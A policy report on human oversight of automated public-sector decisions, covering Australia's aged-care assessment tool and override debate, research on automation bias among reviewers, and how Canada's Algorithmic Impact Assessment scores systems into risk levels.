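Australia's Integrated Assessment Tool (IAT) determines how much government-funded help an older person gets at home. An assessor interviews the person and enters answers about their health, mobility and circumstances. One algorithm then assigns a funding level and another sets the person's priority in the queue, according to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026). The eight levels range from A$10,731 to A$78,106 a year, according to Hindustan Times' *Australia’s aged care algorithm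 is under fire. At last, someone’s listening*. The tool uses fixed rules, and the health department insists it is not AI.

The department originally planned to let assessors change the tool's result. Its May 2025 guidance allowed them to accept or adjust it, and the software had override buttons, according to HelloCare (2025). The department removed this power before the tool went live. Emails in the Department of Health and Aged Care's *Documents related to the Integrated Assessment Tool* (2026) show officials settling "dot points on override" on 14 October 2025, less than three weeks before the launch. Assessors still help prepare a support plan and approve some services, but only within the limits the software sets, according to Social Mag's *Aide à domicile* (2026).

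In its defence, the department says that funding is limited and a standard method shares it out consistently. Two assessors may well judge the same person differently, and an override would let those differences back in. But a standard method can also repeat the same mistake across many cases. If the rules give a lot of weight to physical ability and little to memory, a woman with dementia who is physically able to cook but forgets to turn off the stove will get too little help, and so will other people like her.

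The woman's assessor cannot raise the funding level directly but can change the answers entered into the tool. She might exaggerate the woman's difficulty in walking until the tool produces a suitable level. The woman would get her help, but the department's records would describe the wrong disability, and the weakness in the rules would stay hidden.

### Complaints, reviews and the Ombudsman's report

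An error of one funding level changes a person's funding by roughly A$5,300 to A$20,000 a year. An error in the priority category can lengthen the wait for help, as more than 106,000 people were waiting for their approved level on 30 June 2026. One family complained to the Commonwealth Ombudsman that their mother, who has a progressive neurological disease, would have to wait ten to eleven months. In June the government created a separate priority pathway for people with motor neurone disease, after the tool had repeatedly underestimated the urgency of their cases.

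Ageing Australia, which represents care providers, has collected over 150 examples of incorrect results, according to Aged Care Insite's *Senate votes to reinstate human oversight of aged care assessment tool*. The examples don't show how common such results are, and providers benefit when their clients get more funding.

About 800 people had asked for an internal review by April 2026. Liao reports a later total of 989 in *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway*, compared with 170 in all of 2024–25 under the old system. The tool had been in use for about seven months, so the monthly rate had risen roughly tenfold, though publicity may explain part of the increase.

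By early June the department had finalised 606 of these requests. It changed the result in 132 cases and upheld it in 92, so people won 59% of the reviews it decided on the merits. Another 215 people withdrew, and the department found that 102 requests had no legal standing. As with Medicare appeals, the 59% figure is not the error rate for all assessments.

The Ombudsman, Iain Anderson, opened an investigation in April and published his report on 26 October 2026. He found that the department had administered the system unreasonably and had not carried out two of the Robodebt inquiry's recommendations on automated decisions. The department had cited 22,000 live trials in 2023 and more than 200,000 assessments in 2024–25 as evidence for the tool, but he pointed out that the trials and consultations concerned earlier versions of it and earlier legislation. The department had published information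 about the funding algorithm on 6 October, but he could not yet tell whether outside experts could use it to reproduce a result.

Orange City Life's *Watchdog urges human touch to veto aged care decisions* reports that Anderson considered many of the algorithm's results inappropriate. His report is strong evidence of poor administration, but it is weak evidence about the algorithm's accuracy because he did not test whether the results were clinically correct or measure how often they were wrong.

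He recommended a law that would let the officials who finalise assessments substitute their own decision when a result is clinically inappropriate or against the person's interests. But he also found that the department had not checked whether all assessors had the clinical qualifications they were supposed to have, according to UA.News' *Australian ombudsman calls elderly care assessment algorithm unfair*. An override depends on the judgement of the person using it, so the department would have to check those qualifications first.

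### The Senate's override bill

On 2 July 2026, the Senate passed a bill to restore the override. Only the governing Labor party opposed it (Egan, 2026, *Backtracking Minister promises to act on human oversight of home care algorithm*). The bill would let qualified assessors overturn a result if they believe the tool has understated a person's needs or priority. It still had to pass the House of Representatives, according to an opposition member's statement (Wallace, 2026, *Coalition wins Senate backing to restore human judgement to aged care assessments*). Labor has a majority there. In November, a Senate committee was still calling for the law to allow overrides during the assessment itself (Head Topics' *Senate Report Calls for Human Override of Support at Home Algorithms* summarises its 19 recommendations).

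The government prefers a narrower remedy. Officials can already return an assessment that contains errors to the assessor. In July the aged care minister, Sam Rae, proposed letting them also refer a case to the head of the department, who could then use their own discretion. The government expects a review route for exceptional circumstances to open in January 2027, and an independent review of both algorithms is due in the first half of that year.

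Rae claimed that the Senate's bill would cost A$6 billion to A$11 billion and add about five months to waiting times. Egan calls these figures unsubstantiated. Even if every override gave someone an extra A$20,000 a year, A$6 billion would pay for 300,000 person-years of extra support. The estimate can therefore be right only if assessors would override the tool very often or other costs are large.

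The bill's critics are more convincing when they argue that the override could be unfair to other applicants. Assessors could use it only to raise someone's priority, and when funding is limited, moving one person up the queue makes others wait longer. The override would be worth having if assessors mostly used it where the tool was wrong. Experience elsewhere suggests that this is far from certain, because people with an override often fail to use it when they should and sometimes use it when they shouldn't.

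### How complacency develops

A new reviewer of benefit decisions might at first compare every payslip with the figure on her screen. After several weeks in which the figures nearly always match, she starts to skip the payslips in cases that look routine, which saves her several minutes each time and seldom causes a problem. Soon she checks only what the software has marked as doubtful, and she has no way of noticing an error it has not marked.

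Experiments in the 1990s reproduced this pattern in simulated cockpits. In 1993 Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh asked volunteers to monitor an automated system while doing two other tasks by hand. The volunteers detected about 82% of the system's failures when its reliability kept changing, but only about 33% when its reliability stayed constant. When monitoring was their only task, they did it well. In a 2010 review, Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey concluded that both experts and novices become complacent, and that simple practice does not prevent it.

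Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested 80 students on a similar flight task in 1999. All the students had instruments that were always correct, and some also had a computer that warned them of problems. The computer was usually right, but it made students worse at noticing problems that their instruments showed. When it failed to give a warning, students who had it responded correctly to 59% of the problems, compared with 97% for students without it. When it recommended something that the instruments contradicted, students followed it about 65% of the time. These percentages may not apply to experienced staff, because the study tested students in short sessions.

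Fear of blame can make staff more likely to follow the system's output. A caseworker who accepts a wrong score can blame the software, but if she overrides a correct one, she alone is responsible. An employer can reverse this incentive. In a later experiment by Skitka and her colleagues, participants who were told they would have to account for the accuracy of their decisions made fewer automation-bias errors. Requiring caseworkers to justify only their overrides would probably increase these errors.

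Staff can also lose the skill they need to spot an error. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors find adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. In examinations performed without AI, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients in the three months before the AI was introduced, and in 22.4% of 648 patients in the three months after.

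The Polish doctors were experienced, so the drop is worrying. But the researchers did not assign patients at random, and the two groups may have differed in unmeasured ways. Doctors may also have been busier in the second period. The study cannot prove that using AI caused the drop, but it is a reason to test staff regularly without the software.

### Why rare errors are hard to catch

Suppose a reviewer checks 50 cases a day, spending nine minutes on each, and the software gets 1% of them wrong. On average, there is one error for her to catch in every 15 hours of work, or two days, and on about 60% of days there is none. If she misses an error, she gets no sign of it in her own work. The affected person may complain, but the complaint usually goes to another team.

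People are worse at searching when what they are looking for is rare. Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, had volunteers look for a particular kind of object in cluttered images. The volunteers missed 7% of the objects when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. They had learned that the answer was nearly always "no" and gave up sooner.

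Reading a benefit file differs from searching a picture and may be harder, because a wrong income figure can look normal. Still, the result from picture searches is another reason to expect reviewers to become less effective as the software improves.

### Professionals who followed wrong advice

In a study by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023), *Automation Bias in Mammography*, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from AI. The researchers had deliberately made some of the suggestions wrong. The least experienced radiologists gave the correct rating about 80% of the time after a correct suggestion but only 20% after a wrong one. Among the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82% to 46%.

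*LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) tested people whose work is closer to the cases in this report. The 125 caseworkers, from non-profit organisations in Los Angeles, help people apply for food assistance and had about four years' experience on average. Each answered 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about the programme's rules. A control group of 31 worked alone, and the other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion beside each question. The researchers wrote the suggestions in advance, which let them set the chatbot's accuracy anywhere from 53% to 100%.

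| What the caseworkers saw | Caseworkers' average accuracy |
|---|---|
| No chatbot | 49% |
| Chatbot 53–73% accurate | 57% |
| Chatbot 80–93% accurate | 73% |
| Chatbot 96–100% accurate | 76% |

Even a poor chatbot helped caseworkers on average, but its wrong suggestions made them much more likely to answer those questions incorrectly. On easy questions, which the control group mostly got right, a wrong suggestion cut caseworkers' accuracy by two-thirds. They presumably knew many of these answers but accepted the chatbot's instead.

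The same caseworkers also ignored much good advice. When the chatbot was always right, they could have scored 100% by copying it, but they scored only 65% on hard questions, compared with 22% for the control group. Gosciak and colleagues call this the "AI underreliance plateau". The experiment had only 45 questions and no real clients, so it cannot show whether the caseworkers would have trusted the chatbot more after months of use. More than a third of them also failed an attention check, but the researchers kept them in the main results because divided attention is normal in the job.

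A review may be too short to involve any judgement. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the US insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 payment claims over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the criticism and said the process concerned payment for care that patients had already received. A licensed physician had signed every refusal, but 1.2 seconds is too short to read a medical file. UnitedHealth says that physicians make its coverage decisions, but this shows little about how carefully they review cases without data on how long they spend and which records they open.

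### Staff who disregard the software

Child welfare workers in Douglas County, in the US, paid much less attention to their software. Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, studied transcripts of caseworkers discussing families whose risk an algorithm had scored. The caseworkers paid attention to very high or very low scores and disregarded middling ones. When a score conflicted with their own view, they said the algorithm gave too much weight to a family's history and did not account for its present circumstances. They rarely changed a decision to match the score, though they did not object to algorithms in principle.

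The caseworkers' criticisms of the algorithm may have been correct, or a convenient way to defend what they already thought. The transcripts don't show which, because they record how people reasoned, not which families turned out to need help.

A computer fault at a child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, provided a better test. For a time, the system showed staff some miscalculated risk scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found that staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even though they did not know about the fault and some overrides needed a supervisor's approval. They had other information about the family, including what the caller had told them, and it evidently did not fit the score. This is the most encouraging evidence for letting aged care assessors override the system, because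 they too have other information, from meeting or speaking to the person concerned.

The evidence from American courts is less encouraging. Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied judges who could override an algorithm's bail recommendations. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of their overrides were no better than random choices. The other 10% did better than the algorithm.

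People may also accept some errors more readily than others. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023), by Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc, reports three experiments in the Netherlands, which found no general tendency to trust an algorithm more than a human expert. In the second, the 904 participants followed advice more often when it matched a stereotype about an ethnic group, whether the advice came from software or a person. This pattern did not appear in the third, which involved 1,345 civil servants shortly after the childcare benefits scandal. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination, though this alertness may not last.

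If selective acceptance occurs in an agency, human review will make the agency's errors less equal between groups. Suppose software wrongly flags 200 foreign and 200 Dutch applicants, and officials clear half of the Dutch applicants but only a quarter of the foreign ones. After review, 150 foreign applicants and 100 Dutch ones remain wrongly under suspicion.

### Why people both over-rely and under-rely

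These results seem to conflict, probably because people's trust in software depends on whether they have already formed their own view of a case. People who have tend to stick to their judgement and give the software too little weight, while those who haven't, because they are busy or the case looks routine, tend to accept whatever the screen shows.

In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Nikhil Agarwal, Alex Moehring and Alexander Wolitzky report two problems from one online fact-checking experiment. Participants responded too little to the AI's predictions, mainly because they overestimated how good their own information was. They also put less effort into checking when the AI was confident. The same reviewer can therefore give the system too little weight in cases she has thought about and check too little in others.

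This explanation fits most of the other evidence. The Douglas County caseworkers discussed the families, so they had opinions to defend. Skitka's students waited for the computer to tell them when to look at the instruments. The Los Angeles caseworkers fit the explanation less well, since they abandoned correct answers to easy questions, perhaps because they were unsure of those answers. No study has tested the explanation across all these kinds of work.

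Whether human review helps also depends on how skilled the reviewers are compared with the system. In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone (2024) combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone. Working together tended to improve results when people were better than the AI at the task, and to worsen them when the AI was better. Assessors who know something important that the software lacks are therefore much better placed to override it than reviewers who see only the same data.

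The more accurate the software, the fewer correct outputs its reviewers can overturn before they create more errors than they remove. The table shows this limit for reviewers who catch half of all wrong outputs.

| Software's error rate | Errors caught per 10,000 cases | Correct outputs staff can overturn before review does more harm than good |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1,000 | 12.5% |
| 5% | 250 | 2.6% |
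| 1% | 50 | 0.5% |

Errors often differ in how much harm they do, but the table counts them all equally. If staff can override only refusals, their mistakes are payments to people who do not qualify. These cost money but usually do less harm than leaving someone without care or food, so an agency can reasonably accept more of them than the table implies.

### Judging the case first

One way to make reviewers form their own view is to hide the system's output until they have recorded a decision. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested this and similar methods on 199 people, who had to change the ingredients of a meal with advice from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. Those who had to think before they could use the advice followed wrong suggestions less often than those who received the advice with an explanation. They also liked the system less, and people who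 enjoy demanding thought benefited most.

Having reviewers judge a case before they see the system's answer takes more time, and it may make them cling to their first judgment. It is most useful where a wrong refusal does irreversible harm and the reviewer has information that the software lacks. For routine approvals, it would use up much of the time that automation saves.

Aged care assessors could record the funding level they expect before the IAT produces one. If they disagreed with the tool in 10% of 200,000 assessments a year, a second assessor would have 20,000 cases to examine. That might be too many, since about 113,150 people were waiting for an assessment in October 2025, according to the national audit office's *Aged Care Single Assessment System*. The department could start with disagreements of two or more levels. Even if it kept its ban on overrides, it would learn which groups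 the tool consistently rates lower than assessors do.

### Planted errors

Airports keep baggage screeners alert by inserting images of fake weapons into X-rays of real luggage. A benefits agency could do the same with files containing decisions it knows are wrong. If it added two of these to each reviewer's daily 50 files, each reviewer would see about five errors every two days instead of one, for about 4% more work. Over 20 working days, ten reviewers would see 400 planted errors. If they caught 240, the agency could estimate their catch rate at about 60%, give or take five percentage points, which would be hard to measure otherwise.

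There is some evidence that experiencing a system's errors changes how carefully people check its advice. In *Misuse of automated decision aids* (Bahner, Hüper and Manzey, 2008), some participants experienced a diagnostic aid's failures during training. They later checked its advice more thoroughly than the others did, though not always thoroughly enough. The experiment had only 24 participants. The effect of training may also fade, which is an argument for planting errors throughout the year.

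Planting files with known errors tests reviewers only on errors that the agency can imagine. Under Robodebt, nobody would have planted a false debt based on income averaging, because officials treated such debts as correct. Reviewers may also learn to recognise the planted files, so these have to look like real ones. The agency must also remove them before anyone receives a letter.

### Fewer cases for each reviewer

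An agency can give reviewers more time per case without hiring anyone by having them check only the refusals. If the software refuses ten of a reviewer's 50 cases and she reads only those, she has 45 minutes for each instead of nine. The British recruiters did the opposite when they read the best-scoring applications and glanced at the worst. She would no longer see wrongful approvals, so the agency would need to check a small random sample of approvals separately. The method suits systems that give a plain yes or no better than it suits the IAT, which can harm someone by approving too little.

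Adding a second reviewer is less useful than it seems. If two people each independently catch half of the errors, together they catch 75%. If the second can see that a colleague has approved the case and just signs it, the figure stays at 50%. Parasuraman and Manzey found that automation bias affects teams as well as individuals, and concluded that training or instructions do not prevent it. This is a problem for the EU's AI Act, because it requires that the people overseeing high-risk systems can remain aware of automation bias, and awareness does not give them time to read the case file.

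### What an override rate can show

A low number of overrides could mean that the software is accurate or that nobody is checking its outputs. Agencies often know how many outputs their staff override, and may treat a low number as proof of accuracy. In each row of the table, staff handle 10,000 cases and override 100.

| Wrong outputs | Wrong outputs corrected | Wrong outputs missed | Correct outputs overturned |
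|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 900 | 0 |
| 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 |

The override rate is 1% in every row, but staff make no mistakes in the top row, catch a tenth of the errors in the middle row, and overturn only correct decisions in the last. A target for overrides would not help, because staff could meet it by overturning cases at random. A target for agreement with the software, such as UnitedHealth's alleged 1% limit on departures from predicted stays, gives staff a reason to ignore errors.

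The override rate becomes informative when an agency combines it with an independent measure of accuracy. If an audit finds that 5% of the original outputs were wrong and staff overrode only 1%, they caught at most a fifth of the errors. Comparing reviewers is also useful if the agency assigns cases at random. If one reviewer overrides two cases in 1,000 and a colleague overrides 40, the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance, and a manager should read some of their files to find out who is right. The manager will need a record of each reviewer's reasons, the documents they opened and the time they took.

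To avoid repeating the weakness of the review, auditors should decide a random sample of cases from the original evidence, without seeing the software's or the first reviewer's conclusions. Australia's independent review could do this for the IAT with 1,000 past assessments. If clinicians disagreed with the tool in 100 of them, the disagreement rate would be 10%, with a margin of error of about two percentage points. Two clinicians would have to judge each case separately, because they will sometimes disagree with each other, and not every such case should count as an error by the tool.

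## Canada's impact assessment: adding the factors into a score

A decision needs more human review when a mistake could do more harm, and Canada's federal government has made this a rule for its own departments. Before using an automated decision system, a department must fill in a questionnaire called the Algorithmic Impact Assessment. The answers are scored, and the total places the system in one of four impact levels, which determines the safeguards the department must provide.

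The rule comes from the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. The Secretariat works for the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers that oversees how the government is run. The directive took effect in April 2019 and applies to systems that departments developed or bought after April 2020, according to the Secretariat's wiki page *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision Making*. It therefore excludes older systems, even those whose mistakes could be very harmful.

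### How the points become a level

In May 2026 the questionnaire had 65 risk questions worth up to 169 points, according to the Government of Canada. The questions fall into six areas.

| Risk area | Examples of what it covers | Questions | Maximum points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project | Reasons for automating, groups served | 10 | 22 |
| System | Who built it, what it can do | 9 | 17 |
| Algorithm | Secrecy, how hard it is to explain | 9 | 15 |
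| Decision | Type of decision, such as a benefit or a licence | 1 | 8 |
| Impact | Effects on rights, health and income, and whether they are reversible | 20 | 52 |
| Data | Personal information, security classification, number of sources | 16 | 55 |

The data area can add more points than the impact area, although only the impact area is about the harm itself. The total, as a percentage of 169, determines the level. A score of up to 25% is Level I (little or no impact), 26% to 50% is Level II (moderate), 51% to 75% is Level III (high), and above 75% is Level IV (very high).

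Another 41 questions, worth up to 77 points, cover mitigation, such as consultation, data quality, audit records and privacy. If a department earns at least 80% of these points, it can deduct 15% from the risk score. Otherwise it gets no deduction.

Suppose a system has a raw score of 90, which is 53% of the maximum and puts it in Level III. If the system has at least 62 mitigation points, the department deducts 15% from the raw score. That leaves 76.5 points, or 45% of the maximum, and moves the system to Level II. With 61 mitigation points, it would stay in Level III. The deduction has the same effect on any raw score from 87 to 99.

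### Questions about the main factors

The questions in the next table come from the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025), which does not give their point values. The points come from Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results*, completed on an earlier version of the form. A published assessment shows points only for the answers a department chose.

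| Factor | Question in the 2025 wording | Points on the earlier form |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable people | Does the programme serve equity-denied groups? | 0 for "no" to an older question about vulnerable clients |
| Sensitive data | Does the system use personal information? | 4 for "yes" |
| Sensitive data | Does it use the information in decisions about the same people? | 2 for "yes" |
| Sensitive data | What is the highest security classification of the data? | 1 for Protected A, the lowest protected class |
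| Irreversibility | Are the impacts reversible, likely reversible, difficult to reverse or irreversible? | 1 for "reversible" |
| Duration | Will the impacts be brief, or last months, years or for ever? | 1 for "brief" |
| Explanation | Will the algorithm be difficult to interpret or explain? | 0 for "no" |

Some of these questions measure the factors only roughly. "Equity-denied groups" are groups that face systemic barriers, such as people with disabilities, so the term may not cover someone who is vulnerable only because she has no savings and depends on the payment. A security classification reflects the damage a leak could do, not the risk of discrimination. An applicant's nationality might have a low classification and still lead to discrimination, as it did in the Dutch childcare model. Separate questions in the algorithm area cover protected characteristics and their proxies.

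Scale is the weakest of the measures. Departments state the proportion of their clients the system will apply to, but not the number. A tool that handles all 200 applications for a rare permit is in the top category, while one that handles a fifth of five million benefit claims is in the lowest.

The mitigation questions also cover human control. The 2025 version has questions on training staff to recognise automation bias and on keeping a log of overrides, but no longer includes one on whether staff can override the system. Having an appeals process earned two points on the earlier form. If it still does, a department without one could qualify for the deduction, because it can miss 15 of the 77 points.

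### What each level requires

The table's peer review rules are current and come from the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*. The rest of the table uses the directive's text from before its latest amendments.

| Requirement | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human involvement | None | None | A person makes the final decision | A person makes the final decision |
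| Peer review | None | At least one expert | At least one expert | At least two experts |
| Explanation | General, published | To each person refused | To each person refused | To each person refused |
| Notice | None | Plain-language notice | Notice and a published description of the system | Notice and a published description of the system |
| Staff training | None | Documentation | Documentation and courses | Recurring courses, with proof of completion |
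| Approval | None | None | Deputy head, the department's top official | Treasury Board |

The Canadian government amended the directive on 24 June 2025, partly to make senior officials more accountable, according to its *Progress on AI in government*. The approval rules in particular may have changed as a result.

When the system with 90 points drops from Level III to Level II, the important change is that it may refuse people without an official making the final decision. The minimum number of reviewers and the explanation people receive stay the same. The department reached the lower level through other safeguards, such as audit logs, consultation and a privacy assessment. These are worth having, but logging a wrongful refusal doesn't prevent it.

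### How an employment insurance model reached Level I

Employment and Social Development Canada pays employment insurance benefits to people who have lost their jobs. When new information arrives about a claim, an officer may have to recalculate the benefit. The department had faced about 300,000 of these recalculations a year since 2013, and the number rose to more than 1.7 million during the pandemic. To reduce the backlog, it trained a model to predict whether recalculating an old claim would raise the benefit, lower it or leave it unchanged. It could then close the files where the model predicted no change, except for random spot checks and cases where the claimant asked about the file.

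The model scored 30 points.

| Area | Points | Where they came from |
|---|---|---|
| Project | 2 | Service would be slow without the system |
| Algorithm | 0 | Not secret, not difficult to explain |
| Decision | 1 | Social assistance |
| Impact | 9 | 2 for partial automation, 1 for each of seven questions about harm |
| Data | 18 | 6 for personal information, 4 for using several sources, 4 for connecting to other IT systems, 4 for classification, control and collection |

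The Government of Canada's 2024 instructions show that the form then had a maximum of 126 points, so the model scored 24%, which put it in Level I. Data accounted for 60% of its points. The department had chosen the mildest answer to all seven questions about harm. Those seven answers added fewer points in total than connecting to other IT systems and using several data sources.

Three more points would have put the model in Level II, where it would have needed a peer review. The department had assessed a closely related model on an older form, also published as *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results*. On that form, it answered "yes" when asked whether the project was in an area of intense public scrutiny or frequent litigation, which added three points. In the Level I assessment, it answered "no". If "yes" was still worth three points, that answer alone kept the model out of Level II. At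 least one other changed answer raised the score, because the department answered "no" about connection to other IT systems on the older form and "yes", worth four points, on the newer one.

A peer reviewer could have questioned several of the department's answers. The department said the algorithm was not difficult to explain, but the model was a random forest, which combines the results of many decision trees, and the department acknowledged elsewhere that it could not produce reasons for its outputs. The department also earned a mitigation point for using the information in a closed system with no connection to any other, despite answering that the system would interface with other IT systems.

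The department also reported that the model identified "no change" claims with 90% accuracy. But according to the older assessment, a recalculation had only about a 10% chance of changing the benefit. At that rate, a program that marked all of 10,000 files "no change" would be right 90% of the time and miss all 1,000 files that needed a change. The department may have meant a more demanding measure of accuracy, but the forms do not show how many underpaid people the model would miss.

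The department had reasons to expect little harm. The claims were old and inactive, and the older assessment estimated that a wrongly closed file would cost a claimant a median of $300 and an average of $900, so some people would lose far more than the median. If the model wrongly closed 2% of 300,000 files and the same average applied, 6,000 claimants would lose a total of $5.4 million. Closing these files is still much less dangerous than stopping someone's current income, and a low level may well have been right, but the assessment gives weak support for it.

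### Why a sum can hide irreversible harm

Adding points means a low score in one area can offset a high score in another. The next table compares two invented systems. The first renews commercial permits using data from many agencies, and a mistake delays a permit by a few days. The second uses simple rules and one database to end home care for people with severe disabilities.

| Area | Permit renewals | Home care |
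|---|---|---|
| Project | 12 | 8 |
| System | 10 | 5 |
| Algorithm | 10 | 1 |
| Decision | 1 | 1 |
| Impact | 14 | 48 |
| Data | 45 | 14 |
| Total | 92 (54%) | 77 (46%) |
| Level | III | II |

An official must make the final decision on a permit, but the care system may end someone's care by itself. The permit system is more complicated and more likely to have a technical fault, which is a fair reason to test it carefully, but a fault in it would do far less damage than one in the care system.

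Even a system that earned all 52 impact points and none anywhere else would score only 31%, well inside Level II. It would need about 35 more points from questions on other topics to reach Level III.

Irreversibility by itself has little effect on the score. If the four possible answers are worth one to four points, changing the answer from "reversible" to "irreversible" adds three points, less than 2% of the maximum. The increase is the same whether the system affects a dozen people or a million, and whether or not they can appeal. If the model of harm multiplied these factors instead of adding them, each would change how much the others matter.

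The result can also contradict the directive, which describes the impacts of Level II decisions as likely reversible and short-term, and those of Level IV decisions as irreversible and perpetual. The home care system is rated Level II, although its impacts fit the Level IV description. The 2024 instructions said that reversibility and duration distinguish the levels. The 2026 version lists them alongside the system's context and the risk associated with its data, which is closer to how the scoring works.

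A minimum level would fix the worst cases. For example, any system whose mistakes could do serious and irreversible harm could start at Level III, whatever its total score. This would follow the United Nations guidance, under which one characteristic is enough to make an impact severe. But a single answer would then decide the level, giving departments a strong reason to tick "difficult to reverse" instead of "irreversible". When the answers are added up, departments have less reason to understate any one of them, unless the total is near a boundary between levels, as it was for the employment insurance model.

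### When a department does not know the answer

Under the instructions, a department that doesn't know the answer to a question should choose the lowest-scoring option. Suppose the system with 90 points got eight of them from two questions worth four points each. If the department hadn't found out those two answers, it would have scored zero on both. The total would have been 82, or 49%, putting the system in Level II even though the department had added no safeguards. A department that investigates its system thoroughly can therefore face stricter requirements than one that doesn't.

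The rule is easier to defend at the start of a project. Departments fill in the form at the beginning of the design phase, when they may not yet have chosen a model or a source of data, and again before launch. Assuming the worst about every open question at the design stage would put many harmless projects in a high level. But by the second assessment, a department should know how its system works. Scoring open questions with the lowest option at the design stage and the highest before launch would give departments a reason to answer them in the meantime.

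The newer form lets departments answer "unsure" when asked whether their training data are representative or biased, but they must explain why. Readers of the published form can at least see when nobody has checked.

### Who checks the answers

The department that wants the system also fills in the form, and a lower impact level saves it time and money. The department can try different answers before settling on them, because the online questionnaire shows the score and the government does not receive the drafts, according to the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* start page. A team could do this to learn what makes its system risky, or to find which answer to understate to lower the score.

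Peer review is the main check. Reviewers should first compare the answers with the evidence and confirm the level. If they find discrepancies, the department should address them before the review continues. Reviewers need at least five years' relevant work experience, or an equivalent combination of education and experience. The department must publish their report or a summary of it before launch.

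But the department chooses the reviewers and may pay them, which the peer review guide lists as a possible conflict of interest. It can also reject their recommendations if it gives reasons. Level I systems need no peer review, which is a bigger gap, because a department that understates its score enough to reach Level I avoids the review that might have caught the understatement. The Secretariat could close much of this gap by having outsiders check a random sample of Level I forms.

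Publishing the assessments provides a second check, and it revealed the inconsistencies in the employment insurance assessment. *Governing Algorithmic Systems with Impact Assessments* describes this kind of documentation as a point of leverage for reducing harm, but says the idea "leaves more questions than answers". The documentation provides leverage only if someone outside the government has the time to read the forms and a reason to act on them.

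Kate Kaye of the World Privacy Forum, a research organisation, interviewed immigration lawyer Will Tao for *How Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment Process and Algorithm Has Evolved* (2024). Tao described a tool that sorted work permit applications from young people. The immigration department had published an analysis of the tool's effects by gender and age. Lawyers had previously requested such documents with little success. The analysis helped lawyers discover that travel history, medical requests and country of origin affected how the tool categorised applicants. Lawyers who know this can look for the same factors in a client's refusal.

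### Simplicity, revision and the evidence so far

A fixed questionnaire is quick and cheap, and departments can compare their results. An earlier version had about 80 questions and took at least 35 minutes. A team that finished in 35 minutes would spend less than half a minute on each question, too little time to investigate whether a postcode is a proxy for ethnicity. Still, a completed questionnaire is more useful than a thorough study that departments never start. Because the software is open source, researchers can also test how its scoring works.

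The government has also revised the form repeatedly. Between the 2024 and 2026 versions, the number of risk questions rose from 51 to 65, and the maximum score for the algorithm area rose from six points to 15. The newer questions about protected characteristics and proxies would have been relevant to the Dutch risk model. But as other areas grew, the impact area's share of the total fell from 33% to 31%. Adding questions can therefore reduce the weight given to the most serious harms, even if it makes the assessment more complete.

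Officials have acknowledged other problems. In *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision-Making 3rd Review*, Bitar, Hall and Deshaies listed peer review, explanation and the timing of publication among the directive's challenges and risks. Benoit Deshaies, who helped run the scheme, told Kaye that assessments had improved but varied in quality. Departments did not have to work with his team, and early assessments often came from IT staff, who might know little about law or human rights.

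There is less evidence about how many departments comply. By August 2024 they had published 22 assessments, nearly half of them from the immigration department. These may cover only a small share of the systems that needed one, but it is impossible to tell without a count of those systems. Departments must also keep assessments up to date. The Government of Canada's *Open Government Portal* shows that the immigration department released an assessment for study permit extensions in November 2025 and modified the record in March 2026, though the change could be anything from a new assessment to a corrected file.

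None of this shows that an assessment has led a department to redesign or abandon a system. Departments already have some of the evidence, because they complete the form at the design stage and again before launch, but they have to publish only the final results. If they published both versions, readers could see which answers had changed. The method would have succeeded if, for example, a system moved from "irreversible" to "likely reversible" because the department had decided to keep paying people during appeals. Readers could also ask why an answer had changed when the system had not.

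## EU law: listing high-risk uses and counting risk criteria

Canada's questionnaire gives every system a score, while EU law uses many of the same factors without adding up points. Under the GDPR, regulators count how many of nine warning signs are present, and two are usually enough to call for an impact assessment. The AI Act lists the uses that legislators consider high-risk, so a company mainly has to work out whether its product is on the list.

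### The nine GDPR criteria

Article 35 of the GDPR requires a data protection impact assessment when the use of personal data is "likely to result in a high risk" to people's rights and freedoms. It gives three examples: extensive automated evaluation of people that leads to significant decisions, large-scale use of special categories of data or criminal records, and large-scale monitoring of public places.

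These are only examples, and other uses can be just as risky, so the Article 29 Working Party's *Guidelines on Data Protection Impact Assessment (DPIA)* (2017) set out nine broader criteria. The Working Party brought together national data protection authorities until the EDPB replaced it in 2018.

An organisation that meets two of the criteria should usually carry out an assessment, even if it plans safeguards such as human review. In Canada, by contrast, enough safeguards can lower a system's level. The European rule makes sense because the assessment is meant to test whether the safeguards will work.

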